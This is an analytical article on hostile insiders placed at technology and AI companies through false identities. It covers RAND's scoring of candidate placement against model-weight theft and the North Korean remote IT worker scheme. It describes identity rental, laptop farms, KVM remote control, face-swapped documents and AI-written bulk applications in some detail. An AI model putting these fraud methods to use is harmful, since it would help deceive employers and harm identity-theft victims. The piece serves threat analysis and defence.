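# AI-fabricated identities and deepfakes as a way to place hostile insiders in technology companies

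## What a placed insider is, and why placing one used to take an intelligence service

An insider is someone with legitimate access to an organisation's systems, premises or knowledge, such as an employee, a contractor with a badge or a supplier with a login. Some insiders turn against the organisation years after joining it, for money, out of resentment or under threat. A placed insider is already working for an adversary when the organisation hires them. Intelligence services were placing people this way long before there were computers. Since the late 2010s, North Korea has done something similar on a large scale by having its citizens win remote IT jobs under false names. These workers now use generative AI, which is software that produces text, images, sound and video on request. It can write a job application, alter a photograph, or replace a speaker's face or voice during a live video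 call, which is known as a real-time deepfake.

The worry is that if software can fabricate a false identity, a criminal gang or even one competent fraudster might place an insider in a company that builds frontier AI (the most capable models of the day), which once would have taken a state. This is easily confused with another attack, in which a caller imitates the face or voice of someone the company already trusts. Getting hired under a false identity and impersonating a colleague require different things from an attacker, so evidence that one has become easy is weak evidence about the other.

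### Four routes to an insider's access

CISA, the American agency for cyber and infrastructure security, defines an insider broadly in *Defining Insider Threats*, as anyone who has or had authorised access to an organisation's resources or knowledge of them. A former engineer who remembers how a product works is therefore still an insider. The glossary entry *insider* from NIST, the American standards agency, is narrower and covers those inside the security perimeter who use their access in a way that the people who granted it did not approve.

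A placed insider satisfies both definitions but does not fit neatly into the usual categories. CISA divides insider threats into negligent insiders, accidental ones, malicious employees who want gain or revenge, insiders who collude with someone outside, and third parties such as vendors. It has no category for someone who was already hostile when hired. The motives CISA describes for malicious employees, such as a missed promotion or a dismissal, apply to people who once meant to do the job, so a placed insider may show no such grievance. CISA revised its guide to insider threats in September 2026, and Infosecurity Magazine reported that the new version added material on remote work and on AI used to manipulate or deceive.

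*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by Nevo, Lahav and colleagues for the American research organisation RAND, offers a finer division. It lists 38 ways an attacker might try to steal an AI model. Four are relevant here to the extent that they involve a company's own people, real or pretended: bribery and cooperation, extortion, candidate placement, and social engineering.

In cases of bribery and cooperation, an employee with access sells it or gives it away. Robert Hanssen, who spied for Moscow inside the FBI, said his motive was purely financial. Others act from conviction, which an adversary can supply. RAND points out that a recruiter need not reveal which country or gang is asking, and can pose as whoever the employee would like to help. An engineer who thinks AI is advancing too fast might hand over a file believing this will slow it down.

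Extortion replaces the reward with a threat. A state can threaten to jail an employee's relatives, but even a petty criminal can find out where someone lives and threaten them. Extortionists often create their own leverage by asking for a small improper favour, waiting until the employee has done it, and then threatening to report it unless the employee does more.

In candidate placement, the adversary's agent applies for a job and becomes an insider when the company hires them. The adversary therefore does not have to recruit an existing employee.

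Social engineering means manipulating staff into doing something that helps an attack. It includes impersonating an employee, for example by calling a help desk in a senior engineer's voice and asking for a new password. The caller is still an outsider, relying on the company's trust in the engineer, and has to keep up the deception only until the password arrives. A placed insider has to earn trust as a new employee and keep it through months of meetings, deadlines and contact with colleagues. This is harder, but because the insider isn't posing as an existing colleague, the company won't withdraw their access when the real one appears.

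### What candidate placement demands

In RAND's account, candidate placement begins before a job opens. The adversary employs and trains people and helps them become strong candidates for sensitive roles. RAND judges this much more costly and less opportunistic than the other ways of working through people, but also much more effective at securing reliable and extensive access.

Placing an insider is expensive because somebody has to find a person with real talent for engineering, then support that person through years of study and junior posts that yield nothing. The agent must stay loyal while a legitimate career grows more attractive, and must have a safe way to send material home. Even then, the target may hire someone else. An intelligence service can absorb these costs because it can spread them over many placements, which a gang planning a single theft cannot do. Many organisations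 select candidates by similar criteria, as RAND observes, so one trained agent can suit several employers with small adjustments. A service that places people regularly can also draw on agents whose training began long before it chose the target.

RAND offers three historical examples, with a line for each, and they are of uneven quality.

Kim Philby fits the definition because Soviet intelligence recruited him in 1934, six years before he joined the British secret service (MI6, though RAND has him in MI5), where he rose to run its work against the Soviet Union. Marcus Klingberg, deputy head of Israel's institute for biological research, passed Moscow information about chemical and biological weapons. He was a placed insider only if he was working for the Soviet Union before he took up that research. That is a natural suspicion, since he had served in the Red Army before emigrating to Israel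 in 1948, but RAND does not show that it is true.

Hanjuan Jin hardly fits the description of a placed insider. She was a software engineer who had been at Motorola for years when customs officers stopped her at a Chicago airport in 2007 with more than a thousand of the company's documents. A judge later convicted her of stealing trade secrets and acquitted her of economic espionage for China. She stole from her employer, but nothing in the case suggests that anyone trained her for the post. A better example appears elsewhere in RAND's catalogue, under bribery and cooperation. Ana Montes had already agreed to work for Cuba when she joined the Defense Intelligence Agency in 1985, and she spied within American intelligence for well over a decade.

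Philby and Montes both applied under their own names, with genuine degrees, and concealed their allegiance. Classical placement therefore does not need a false identity, meaning the name, documents, photographs and work history under which an applicant poses. A false identity lets an adversary use a person the employer would otherwise turn away, for example because they live in the wrong country, are under sanctions, or have no record worth showing. Generative AI may well help adversaries disguise such people, but it does not obviously help them produce insiders like Philby.

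### Who could do it in 2024

RAND compares attackers by sorting their operations into five operational capacity classes, OC1 to OC5, each of which includes all the abilities of the classes below it. It scores the feasibility of each attack method for each class from 1 to 5. The table defines the classes and gives their scores for the four methods described above; bribery and extortion have identical scores.

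| Class | Comparable to | Time | Budget, up to | Candidate placement | Bribery or extortion | Social engineering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1: amateur attempts | One person with limited security expertise | Several days | $1,000 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| OC2: professional opportunists | One broadly capable person | Several weeks | $10,000 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| OC3: crime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals | Several months | $1 million | 1 | 4 | 5 |
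| OC4: standard operations by leading institutions | 100 people from varied professions | A year | $10 million | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| OC5: top-priority state operations | 1,000 people with skills years ahead of the public state of the art | Years | $1 billion | 5 | 5 | 5 |

Each budget covers one operation and excludes what the attacker already owns. An OC4 operation also has state resources such as legal cover and the interception of communications. The leading nations can mount more than a hundred of these a year, while only a handful of operations reach OC5. The OC3 class contains both the disgruntled employee acting alone and the famous hacking group. RAND grouped them because defending against either takes a comparable investment, and it scored the class on each attack by whichever member would be best at it.

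A score of 1 means up to a 20% chance of success, 2 means 20–40%, 3 means 40–60%, 4 means 60–80%, and 5 means more than 80%. The experts estimated that a syndicate with a million dollars had at most a 20% chance of placing a candidate, but a more than 60% chance of bribing or threatening someone already there. They gave an ordinary operation by a major intelligence service roughly even odds of placing someone, and gave an amateur with a thousand dollars the same odds of succeeding through social engineering.

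Nevo and colleagues asked how likely a single operation was to succeed against a single arbitrary target, which they took to be an average technology company with only the security measures that are available everywhere. The only personnel measure they list for such a company is basic security training for new staff. An operation counted as a success if it directly advanced the attacker towards stealing the model, even if it did not deliver the whole model. The probability had to account for whether the weakness exists, whether the attacker can exploit it, and whether the attacker would be willing to go ahead, given the cost and the risk.

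The scores are based on expert judgment. RAND interviewed 32 people for the report as a whole. Six worked on information security in national security agencies, and six were prominent in the security industry. Fourteen were senior staff at frontier AI companies, eight of them in security, and four were independent experts who had previously worked at such companies. Two were insider threat specialists. The experts first gave estimates, then commented on RAND's draft scores, and finally debated them in workshops. Because some gave ranges or comments instead of numbers, each published score is a rounded estimate of the experts' central view, not an arithmetic mean. RAND also set aside claims that known cases contradicted, such as a claim that a class of attacker could not do something several of its members had already done.

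In its 2024 table of scores, RAND put an asterisk against attacks whose nature it believed could change very rapidly. Social engineering, which deceives existing employees, has one, as do password cracking and attacks specific to AI systems. Candidate placement does not, nor does any other human intelligence method. A later RAND study, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), still describes placement as costly but highly effective.

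### What an insider could steal

The 2024 scores concern the theft of model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model. Weights are the obvious target because they contain the result of expensive training. Training reportedly cost $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, while a thief who has the weights needs only the model's design and enough computing power to run it. Weights are bulky, and a company can keep them on a few guarded servers. Algorithmic insights, the techniques and know-how that improve AI systems, are much harder to confine because they are in code, documents and people's heads. An insight may be short enough to pass on in conversation, so an insider without access to the weights could still learn something valuable. In testimony to the US Senate, Toner (2026) named insider threats among the ways Chinese companies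 could acquire American models and algorithmic secrets.

### The argument, and its first premise

The case for alarm runs as follows.

1. Placing an insider used to need a capable state.
2. Generative AI now does the scarce work, which is creating a false identity and performing it.
3. The work that remains is within reach of weaker attackers.
4. A job won in this way gives access that matters at an AI developer.

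Therefore weaker attackers can gain insider access at AI developers.

"Weaker" here means OC3 and below, which covers criminal groups, small teams and individuals. If weaker attackers can do what remains, and the resulting job gives access that matters, then the conclusion holds whether or not placing an insider ever took an intelligence service. The claim about the past supports a separate idea, that placement has become easier and that AI is the reason. If that claim is false, the danger might be just as real, but it would be older than the technology people blame for it, and defences aimed at deepfakes might miss most of it.

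The main evidence that placement needed a capable state is the row of scores that runs 1, 1, 1, 3, 5. These scores are expert judgements, not counts of attempts and successes. Two of the 32 interviewees were insider-threat specialists, and most experts commented on only a minority of the attacks, so the number who thought seriously about candidate placement may have been small. RAND does not report it. Views on human intelligence varied a great deal, but across the whole list of attacks the experts agreed much more about weak attackers than about strong ones, so the three 1s probably deserve more confidence than the 3. Secrecy would also limit any panel. The national security experts RAND consulted said that most of the advanced state attacks they knew of had never become public, and outsiders are especially unlikely to hear of a well-placed insider.

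The definitions also account for some of the result. An OC3 operation consists of information security professionals who work for several months, and people with human intelligence experience first appear at OC4. Several months is too short to train a candidate and then place them, however skilled the group, and recruitment and a probationary period could take that long without any training. Unwillingness also lowers the score, because a syndicate that could probably bribe an employee has little reason to spend years developing one. A score of 1 for such a group may therefore reflect that placement would be a poor choice as much as that it would be impossible.

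RAND scored one operation against one target, and warned that the chance of at least one success is higher when there are many attempts. If a false applicant has a 5% chance of success at each company, well inside the range that RAND scores as 1, the chance of at least one success over twenty independent attempts is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. This helps an attacker who will take a job anywhere much more than one who wants a job at a particular AI developer, since there are few such companies, and repeated applications to the same one are not independent if the same flaw gives each of them away.

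False applicants, above all North Korean workers, were taking low-level remote jobs wherever they could get them well before 2024, and the American government warned employers about them in 2022. An applicant for a routine programming contract, whom the employer will never meet, needs a plausible name, some papers and enough skill to get by. Nobody has to groom them for a sensitive post. North Korea is a capable state, and RAND cites an estimate that it spends $400 million to $800 million a year on cyber operations. But if each hire was cheap, that spending does not show that only a government could have afforded to place these workers.

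These hires do not refute RAND's score either, because a contractor who maintains a retailer's website has not advanced towards anybody's model weights and so would not count as a success under RAND's test. As far as expert judgement can establish, placing a prepared person in a sensitive role did take a capable state. But getting a false person hired at all took nothing like an intelligence service's long preparation, and people were doing it before generative AI could help much. For the argument to hold, AI must close the gap between getting a routine remote job and getting a sensitive role, which takes much more than making a false applicant look convincing.

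The distinction matters in practice because RAND used the scores to decide when defences become necessary. It generally assigned measures against an attack to the lowest security level whose matching class of attacker scored above 1. For candidate placement, that level is OC4. Based on the 2024 scores, a company that plans to stop criminals first and intelligence services later would have no particular reason to look for placed candidates. If the true figure for a criminal syndicate is now 25% rather than 15%, the score rises to 2, and under RAND's rule the company should already be looking for them.

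## How the North Korean remote worker scheme operates

North Korean programmers hold most of their foreign jobs unlawfully. A 2017 UN Security Council resolution gave every member state until December 2019 to send home North Koreans earning money on its territory, and another bars new work permits for them without special approval. An applicant who admitted to being North Korean would therefore be rejected regardless of skill. The scheme gets around this by giving a competent programmer someone else's name, a computer in the country where they claim to live, and an account to receive the pay, most of which goes to the North Korean state.

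American prosecutions have exposed much of how the scheme works, and two government documents supply the rest. The first is the U.S. State Department, Treasury Department and FBI's *Guidance on the Democratic People's Republic of Korea Information Technology Workers* (2022). The second, which is fuller, is the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team's *The DPRK's Violation and Evasion of UN Sanctions* (2025). Eleven countries formed this team in October 2024, after a Russian veto ended the UN panel that had monitored the sanctions, according to Global Sanctions' *US Department of State statement on DPRK sanctions monitoring report* (2026). The team had access to intelligence and to security companies' files, but it credits many findings only to an unnamed member government, so outsiders cannot check them.

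### Training and posting

North Korea picks promising pupils at secondary schools such as Kumsong Academy and sends the best to a few competitive university programmes. The State Department, Treasury and FBI estimate that about 30,000 students study information and communications technology at three leading universities. Graduates who become IT workers train further at regional centres or abroad. The state therefore spends a long time preparing them, as in RAND's candidate placement, but it trains programmers in bulk for whatever work they can find.

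Most of the organisations that post the workers belong to the weapons programme. A bureau of the Munitions Industry Department sends the majority of workers, and other organisations report to the atomic energy ministry or the armed forces. Most workers go to China, and smaller groups go to Russia, Laos and several African countries. A growing number work from North Korea. Some workers have entered Russia on student visas.

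The workers live and work in teams. A manager is responsible for the team's earnings and makes sure each member has identity documents and payment accounts. State security officers watch some teams for signs of defection. The monitoring team describes one group of 15 people who live in the dormitory of a clothing factory near Dandong, on the Chinese side of the border. They build gambling websites in teams of four, typically asking $5,000 for a site and $2,000 to $5,000 a month to maintain it. Experienced members of a delegation in Laos taught newcomers English and technical skills before leaving. The American agencies also cite credible reports of excessive hours, constant surveillance and, in some cases, forced labour.

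### A name and an application

A worker can steal an identity, rent one or assemble one from real and invented parts. In 2022 the State Department, Treasury and FBI described workers who altered documents in Photoshop, or paid a forger to do it, to combine their own photograph with a real person's details. Members of the Dandong group pasted their own portraits onto pictures of Chinese identity cards they had found online. They then looked up the cards' owners on LinkedIn and copied their career histories.

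Renting an identity is simpler on freelance platforms, where programmers bid for short contracts that companies advertise. The owner of a genuine account passes the platform's identity check and then lets the worker control the account through the owner's computer. Brokers arrange these rentals for money. Prosecutors allege that Oleksandr Didenko, a Ukrainian who ran a website called upworksell.com, managed as many as 871 such identities, according to the IRS's *Charges and seizures brought in fraud scheme* (2024). He had sent or received $920,000 since July 2018.

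A private company told the monitoring team that by 2025 other Ukrainian brokers were selling packages of verified accounts on freelance, networking and payment sites for $120 to $160. Some recruited through job boards and TikTok, and "business trainers" taught Ukrainians to rent out laptops to clients they described as Chinese. The trainers listed prices of $70–100 for a laptop, $7–10 for a mobile router, $5–7 for a SIM card and $7–35 for somebody's identity documents, so an identity with equipment cost about $90 to $150. RAND's weakest class of attacker, with $1,000 to spend on an operation, could buy several. Such a package is enough to open a freelance account, but a salaried job at an American company usually requires a stolen American identity and an American address.

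Once the worker has a name to use, they bid for contracts, answer job advertisements, or approach recruiters on LinkedIn and Discord. Workers make many attempts to make up for rejections. In late 2024 one worker ran at least 12 personas across Europe and the United States, gave recruiters invented references, and used some of the personas to vouch for others. Workers who were hired recommended other North Koreans to the same employer. In 2022 workers still preferred text chat to video calls. Their managers hired foreigners to deal with customers when a North Korean might have been found out, and most of these foreigners did not know whom they were working for.

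### The facilitator and the laptop

A company usually ships a remote employee a laptop and can see roughly where it connects to the internet, so someone has to receive the laptop in the country where the employee claims to live. A facilitator is a person in that country who provides a worker abroad with an address, an identity, a bank account or help with physical tasks. A home or office where a facilitator keeps many of these laptops running is called a laptop farm.

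Christina Chapman ran a laptop farm from a house in Litchfield Park, Arizona, between October 2020 and October 2023. The overseas workers applied for remote jobs, often through staffing agencies, as Americans whose identities they had stolen or borrowed. The scheme caused false information to be sent to the Department of Homeland Security more than 100 times. When an application succeeded, the employer sent a laptop to Chapman. She kept it connected and let the worker control it from abroad with remote-access software, so the employer saw an American internet address. Notes in the house listed the company and stolen name for each laptop. She also shipped 49 laptops and other devices overseas, several of them to a Chinese city on the North Korean border.

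Agents searched the house in October 2023 and seized more than 90 laptops. The IRS's *Arizona woman sentenced for $17M information technology worker fraud scheme* (2025) gives the final figures as 309 American companies and two foreign ones, 68 stolen identities, and more than $17 million in revenue. Prosecutors counted companies rather than jobs, so a company that hired two of the workers appears once. On average, workers used each identity at between four and five companies, and each company paid about $55,000, less than a year's salary for most American software developers. Many of the jobs must therefore have been short, part-time or badly paid.

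The employers included a top-five television network, an aerospace manufacturer, a car maker and a Silicon Valley technology company. The workers deliberately targeted some of them, and kept a collection of job postings from companies they particularly wanted to enter. They also tried three times to get into two American government agencies and generally failed.

Chapman pleaded guilty in February 2025 to conspiracy to commit wire fraud, aggravated identity theft and conspiracy to launder money. In July a judge sentenced her to 102 months in prison and ordered her to forfeit $284,556 that was due to go to the North Koreans. She also had to pay $176,850, the amount Fortune (2025) reported she had charged them for her help. Her fee was about 1% of what the operation brought in.

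Another operation was better organised. Kejia Wang of New Jersey travelled to Shenyang and Dandong in 2023 to discuss the work with people there, including a former classmate he knew to be North Korean. He supervised at least five facilitators, who together kept hundreds of company computers in their homes. They connected laptops to KVM switches, which carry keyboard, video and mouse signals to someone elsewhere, so a worker could operate a laptop without installing remote-access software on it. Kejia Wang and one facilitator, Zhenxing Wang, also set up shell companies, such as Hopana Tech, that made the workers look like employees of small American firms.

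Kejia Wang and Zhenxing Wang both pleaded guilty and were sentenced to 108 and 92 months in prison, respectively. According to the U.S. Justice Department's *Two U.S. Nationals Sentenced for Facilitating Fraudulent Remote Information Technology Worker Scheme* (April 2026), their operation used at least 80 stolen identities to place workers at more than 100 companies and brought in over $5 million. It cost those companies at least $3 million in legal fees, network repairs and other damage. The six American facilitators together earned nearly $700,000, a far larger share of the revenue than Chapman's fee.

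Workers from different teams use the same facilitators. One of Didenko's customers asked him to send a laptop from one of his American farms to Chapman's. According to the monitoring team, Didenko was supporting at least 300 North Korean workers when Polish police arrested him in May 2024. Some of them soon lost jobs at two or more American companies because they could no longer access their computers. Even a skilled programmer with a convincing name needs someone to house the computer. In June 2025 the U.S. Justice Department announced searches of 29 known or suspected laptop farms in 16 states and the seizure of about 200 computers.

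### Pay and the state's share

Chapman received wages by direct deposit into her own accounts, forged the signatures of the supposed employees on payroll cheques, and sent the proceeds abroad. Employers reported the income to the tax authorities in the names of the people whose identities the workers used, which created false tax liabilities for more than 70 Americans.

Freelancers more often take payment through services such as Payoneer, PayPal and Wise, using accounts that other people have opened for them. One collaborator in Argentina maintained more than 20 Payoneer accounts for two workers. She paid a network of mostly Argentine account holders to use their identities and helped with security questions and login codes. Because payment companies keep closing such accounts, workers increasingly convert their earnings into cryptocurrency. A broker, usually in China, then exchanges it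 for ordinary money, less a commission. The monitoring team names a North Korean bank official in Shenyang who processed nearly $4 million through Chinese bank cards in late 2023 for IT workers and others.

The state takes a share of workers' income at several points. Workers must usually send half to the organisation that posted them, and the government takes at least another 5–10%. Workers also have to pay superiors and partners, so they may keep as little as 5–10%. This matches an earlier statement by the State Department, Treasury and FBI that North Korea withholds up to 90% of its overseas workers' wages.

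Managers set monthly quotas, generally at least $10,000 per worker, though one manager in Russia set targets ranging from $3,500 to $100,000. These quotas help explain why workers hold several jobs at once. They also affect which jobs workers want, because a manager who must meet a monthly quota has good reason to prefer an easy contract to a sensitive post that would take a year of preparation to win.

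### What was in place before generative AI

The scheme was at least several years old when ChatGPT, the chatbot that brought generative AI into general use, appeared in November 2022. In 2018 the United States sanctioned Yanbian Silverstar, a nominally Chinese technology firm run by North Koreans. The firm had created a front company in Russia to get round the identity requirements of freelance job sites. UN investigators first reported on the workers in 2019, and suspected that North Korea's Munitions Industry Department alone had by then sent at least 1,000 of them abroad. Developers from the organisation behind one of the teams in Laos worked for the same American software company for eight years, until November 2024.

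Court cases also describe schemes that began before ChatGPT came out. The U.S. Justice Department's *Two North Korean Nationals and Three Facilitators Indicted* announced charges in January 2025 over a scheme that allegedly began in April 2018. TechTarget reported that it lasted until August 2024 and deceived at least 64 American businesses. Chapman's scheme had been running for 25 of its 36 months when ChatGPT came out. Her method did not need AI, but the published totals cover the whole period, so they do not rule out that AI helped the workers get more jobs in the final year.

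Guidance published by the State Department, Treasury and FBI in 2022, six months before ChatGPT was released, covers nearly every step of the scheme. The agencies described stolen and rented identities, forged diplomas and driving licences, invented work histories, and the use of remote desktop software to control other people's computers. They told employers to be suspicious when a new hire wanted a laptop sent to an unfamiliar address. They also recommended video interviews to verify identity, which suggests that the workers still had difficulty appearing live on camera.

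This weakens part of the second premise, that generative AI now does the scarce work of creating a false identity and performing it. People could already buy identities good enough for remote work. If AI has removed a bottleneck, it was more likely in the performance, where the applicant has to write, speak and appear as the person on the documents.

### How large the scheme is

The figures in circulation mix counts from criminal cases with intelligence estimates.

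| Quantity | Figure | Where it comes from | Kind of number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies in the Chapman case | 309 American, 2 foreign | Investigation and guilty plea (IRS) | Count |
| Companies in the Wang case | More than 100 | Investigation and guilty pleas (U.S. Justice Department) | Rounded count |
| Companies in the January 2025 indictment | At least 64 | Prosecutors' allegation (TechTarget) | Minimum count |
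| Workers outside North Korea, 2023 | 3,000 to 10,000 | UN panel, quoted by the monitoring team | Estimate |
| Workers outside North Korea, early 2025 | 1,000 to 2,000 | A member government of the monitoring team | Estimate |
| Workers inside North Korea, early 2025 | 450 to 1,200 | Member governments of the monitoring team | Estimate |
| Revenue in 2024 | $350 million to $800 million | A member government of the monitoring team | Estimate, with no calculation shown |

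Nobody has a count of all the companies affected. The three cases involve about 475 companies if none appears twice, and they include only companies that investigators identified.

The fall in the number of workers abroad between 2023 and 2025 may be real, because China sent groups home and North Korea has been moving the work inside its own borders. But the two estimates come from different bodies, and the later one is deliberately conservative. The number may also have risen since then, as Russia was expecting between 350 and 1,800 IT workers during 2025, among a much larger group of North Korean labourers.

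Sources repeat the revenue range more often than any other, and they tend to leave out its lower end. In 2025, Fortune cited an older estimate of up to $600 million a year. In August 2026, Holland & Knight (2026), an American law firm, told its clients that the schemes generate an estimated $800 million annually, which is the top of the 2024 range of $350 million to $800 million.

The lower part of the revenue range fits the other evidence better than the top. The early 2025 estimates add up to between 1,450 and 3,200 workers at home and abroad. If each earned $10,000 a month, which is both the usual minimum quota and the reported average for workers overseas, the total would be $174 million to $384 million a year. To reach $800 million, 3,200 workers would have to average $250,000 each. In 2022 the American agencies said an individual could earn $300,000 "in some cases". The $800 million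 figure is still possible if there are many more workers than the conservative estimate allows.

Chapman's operation, which the Justice Department called one of the largest it had charged, brought in less than $6 million a year. It would take about sixty operations of that size to make $350 million. Either most of the income comes by other routes, such as freelance work, much of which needs no American laptop farm, or investigators have found only a small part of the network.

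### What the workers do with their access

The State Department, Treasury and FBI wrote that the workers normally do ordinary development work. Their quotas give them a reason to keep earning a salary, and a programmer who steals soon after being hired gives up later wages. No published figure gives the proportion who steal. Known cases are a poor guide because theft draws attention, while a false employee who does adequate work may never be discovered.

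Some of these workers have stolen money. Developers at one American company charged its payment account for more than $50,000 in 30 small instalments over several months, without the company noticing. One or more probable North Korean workers joined the developers of Munchables, an online game that ran on cryptocurrency. They altered the game's smart contracts, the programs that hold and release users' funds, and drained about $62.5 million in March 2024.

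The thieves had planned the theft better than they had planned how to move the money. They had taken more than 17,000 units of the currency, but some services for moving it elsewhere accepted only three units at a time, and the main alternative imposed a 14-day wait. They cashed out $6,220 and returned the rest the next day. 38 North's *Assessing the MSMT's DPRK IT Worker Threat Report* (2025) infers that these were contract programmers with little skill in laundering, and warns against treating every IT worker as a member of a state hacking unit. The two groups do sometimes work together, since some workers have shared their access with hackers or helped to sell stolen data.

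The monitoring team lists three other cryptocurrency thefts by IT workers in 2024 and gives amounts for two of them, which total $4.6 million. North Korean hackers stole at least $1.19 billion that year, mostly by breaking in from outside. Judging from the known cases, North Korea gains far more from a hired worker's wages than from any cryptocurrency the worker steals.

The value of stolen code and documents is harder to estimate. Members of the Dandong group sold account information taken from gambling sites they maintained. In the Wang case, someone overseas used a company laptop between January and April 2024 to copy files from a Californian defence contractor that develops AI-powered equipment. Some of the files were marked as controlled under American arms-export rules. The contractor was not a frontier AI developer, but the theft shows that someone in a scheme built around wages will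 take sensitive technical material when the job gives them access to it.

Extortion usually follows dismissal. Mandiant, a security firm owned by Google, found that extortion attempts had increased since late October 2024 and that the workers were targeting larger organisations. Recently fired workers threatened to publish their former employers' data, including source code for internal projects, or give it to a competitor. Before then, a dismissed worker would often recommend another of their own personas for the vacancy. Mandiant tentatively suggests that workers who suspect their employer has discovered their identity have no hope of being rehired, and so have less to lose. An employer may not think of cutting off a false employee's access until long after that person has copied the files.

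### Europe, other trades and the 2026 alert

As American prosecutions multiplied, the workers looked elsewhere. Mandiant saw more of them targeting companies in Germany, Portugal and the United Kingdom during 2024, including defence subcontractors and government contractors. Some had found European jobs earlier. One, based in Laos and using a Ukrainian identity, earned more than €200,000 from a European manufacturer between August 2022 and July 2023. One of the monitoring team's governments thinks Western sympathy after Russia's invasion may have made Ukrainian names especially useful.

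There is less evidence of work outside software, and the clearest example is animation. Animation studios, like software companies, send work to people they never meet. Researchers at 38 North found a badly configured North Korean server holding instructions for animators, who had posed as people of other nationalities to work on projects for companies including Amazon, HBO Max and several Japanese studios. In another case, a worker took the unusual role of senior leader at an American start-up in 2022, commissioned up to $250,000 of work on its behalf, and could pass jobs to other North Koreans.

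On 31 July 2026, eleven governments issued a joint warning, the FBI's *Alert to Countries, Companies, and Other Entities Regarding North Korean IT Workers* (2026). They called the workers an insider threat and linked them to the theft of data and cryptocurrency. According to IANS's *South Korea, US, nine other countries issue joint alert* (2026), they also said the workers were using AI to hide their identities and urged companies to strengthen identity checks. The United States, Japan and South Korea had made much the same charges in August 2025 (Insurance Journal, 2025). The wider group adds diplomatic weight but little independent confirmation, because the eleven signatories that Baker McKenzie lists are also the countries that run the monitoring team.

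North Korea rejected the accusation within days. RTHK (2026), Hong Kong's public broadcaster, citing North Korea's state news agency, reported that a government spokesperson called it "illogical" for the United States, which has the world's biggest cyber force, to complain of cyber threats from others. This objection concerns who is making the charge and does not explain the laptops in Chapman's house, or why Kejia Wang, who admitted his part in the fraud, went to China to discuss it with a North Korean he had known as a student.

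## What generative AI does in the application and on the job

The North Korean workers already had false names, forged papers and paid jobs when ChatGPT appeared, so the premise that AI now does the work few people could do needs evidence of what AI has added. This section looks for that evidence in photographs and documents, applications, interview answers and the job itself, leaving aside live face-swapping.

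The evidence comes from companies that each saw one part of the scheme, not from a controlled comparison of false applicants with and without AI. A login provider saw which websites facilitators used, a code-hosting company read workers' files, an investigations firm gained a source inside a cell, and AI developers read what people typed into their models. Several of these companies also sell protection against false applicants, which gives them a reason to make the scheme look formidable.

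### Photographs and documents

A worker with a stolen identity needs a photograph that matches whoever will appear on camera, and matching documents. In 2022, making these took some skill with Photoshop or money for a forger. Microsoft's *AI as tradecraft* (2026) reports that North Korean workers have since used a face-swapping application to put their faces into stolen documents and to make polished portraits for their CVs. Some used one generated portrait, with slight changes, for several personas. Microsoft published two CVs for supposedly different people that show the same face on different backgrounds, which is direct evidence of the practice but does not show how common it is.

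Unit 42, the research arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found further traces of the workers in a leak from Cutout.pro, an AI image-editing service. The leaked records contained "scores" of email addresses that Unit 42 thought likely belonged to the workers' operations. It gave no exact count and did not explain how it linked the addresses to North Korea. It published one pair of pictures showing an operator before and after a face swap. An address in the records shows that somebody opened an account, but not that an employer ever saw an edited picture.

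GitLab, which hosts software projects, gave much more detail in February 2026, after reading the private files of accounts it had banned for links to North Korea. One set of files belonged to a small team building a system to produce false identities in bulk. In September 2024 the team uploaded its own database by mistake. Parts of the database were encrypted, but the team's code contained the key.

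The database held 135 identities. Most often they claimed to live in Serbia, and the rest claimed to live in ten other countries in Eastern Europe and Southeast Asia. The team collected photographs from social media and AI image generators, swapped faces between them to make new ones, and put these into fake passports from an illegal document service. It had not paid for the passports, so it removed the watermarks with an automated Photoshop routine. Its programs then opened email and professional networking accounts and wrote to potential clients. The database listed more than 73,000 potential clients.

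AI's documented role here was making the faces. The document service, the Photoshop routine and the scripts that ran the accounts were ordinary fraud and automation tools, and people could manage many identities with them alone. Another operator whose files GitLab found ran at least 21 personas between May 2021 and February 2025, and used Photoshop to put their own photo into stolen American documents.

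Just over 40% of the team's attempts to pass identity checks succeeded. GitLab has no comparable figure for conventional forgeries, so it is unclear whether AI-made faces did better or worse. But a team that can easily make another identity can keep going even if most of its attempts fail. The team used its personas to gain access to at least 48 private codebases. It copied them with a tool that also stopped its members from submitting work under the wrong name. The count of 135 dates from early in the project, and work on the system increased sharply over the next three months.

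Convincing identities still take enough work that operators don't make a new one every time. Group-IB, a security firm that extended the investigation beyond the accounts GitLab had exposed, found workers reusing the same code, email accounts and supporting documents across several personas as late as March 2026. Reuse helps investigators link the personas, so the workers presumably did it to save effort.

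### Applications in bulk

Chatbots are well suited to reading a job advertisement, tailoring a CV to it, writing a cover letter and filling in the application form, all in good English. Microsoft saw workers ask for lists of names that fit a nationality, and for summaries of the skills listed in advertisements, which they used to tailor a persona to the role. Microsoft's *Jasper Sleet*, named after the company's label for one group of these workers, dates their use of AI to 2024.

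*Deceptive Employment Scheme* (2025), by ChatGPT's developer OpenAI, describes similar activity by accounts that the company banned in February 2025. According to The Korea Times (2025), their users had produced CVs, online job profiles and cover letters for fictitious applicants. OpenAI published a second case study under the same title in June. Both times, the company said it could not determine the users' locations or nationalities. In the first case, it suspected a link to North Korea because the users behaved like workers whom Microsoft and Google had already described, but an unrelated fraudster applying for remote jobs under false names might leave much the same traces.

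Okta, which manages logins for other businesses, examined which online services the facilitators signed into. Its April 2025 report, *How AI services power the DPRK’s IT contracting scams*, covers people whom American authorities or trusted third parties had identified as North Korea's agents. The facilitators used tools that test a CV against employers' screening software, and others that fill in application forms and track the results. They also used platforms meant for recruiters. Okta suggests that they could have advertised fake vacancies there to study how genuine applicants wrote and which CVs the software preferred. This is a hypothesis, because Okta could see only which services they signed into and inferred the purpose from what each service offers.

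The best evidence about volume comes from Nisos, an American investigations firm. In June 2025 someone posing as an AI architect in Florida applied to Nisos for a remote job, using a CV that the firm's *Exposing a Fraudulent DPRK Candidate* (2026) describes as AI-created. Infosecurity Magazine's *North Korean Hiring Fraud Runs on AI and US Laptop Farms* reports that the CV repeated the job advertisement almost word for word and listed tools that did not exist when the applicant claimed to have used them. Nisos did not hire the applicant. Its *Inside a DPRK Employment Fraud Operation* reports that the firm worked with law enforcement to use the applicant as an unwitting source for several months, and so learned about a cell of 22 operatives.

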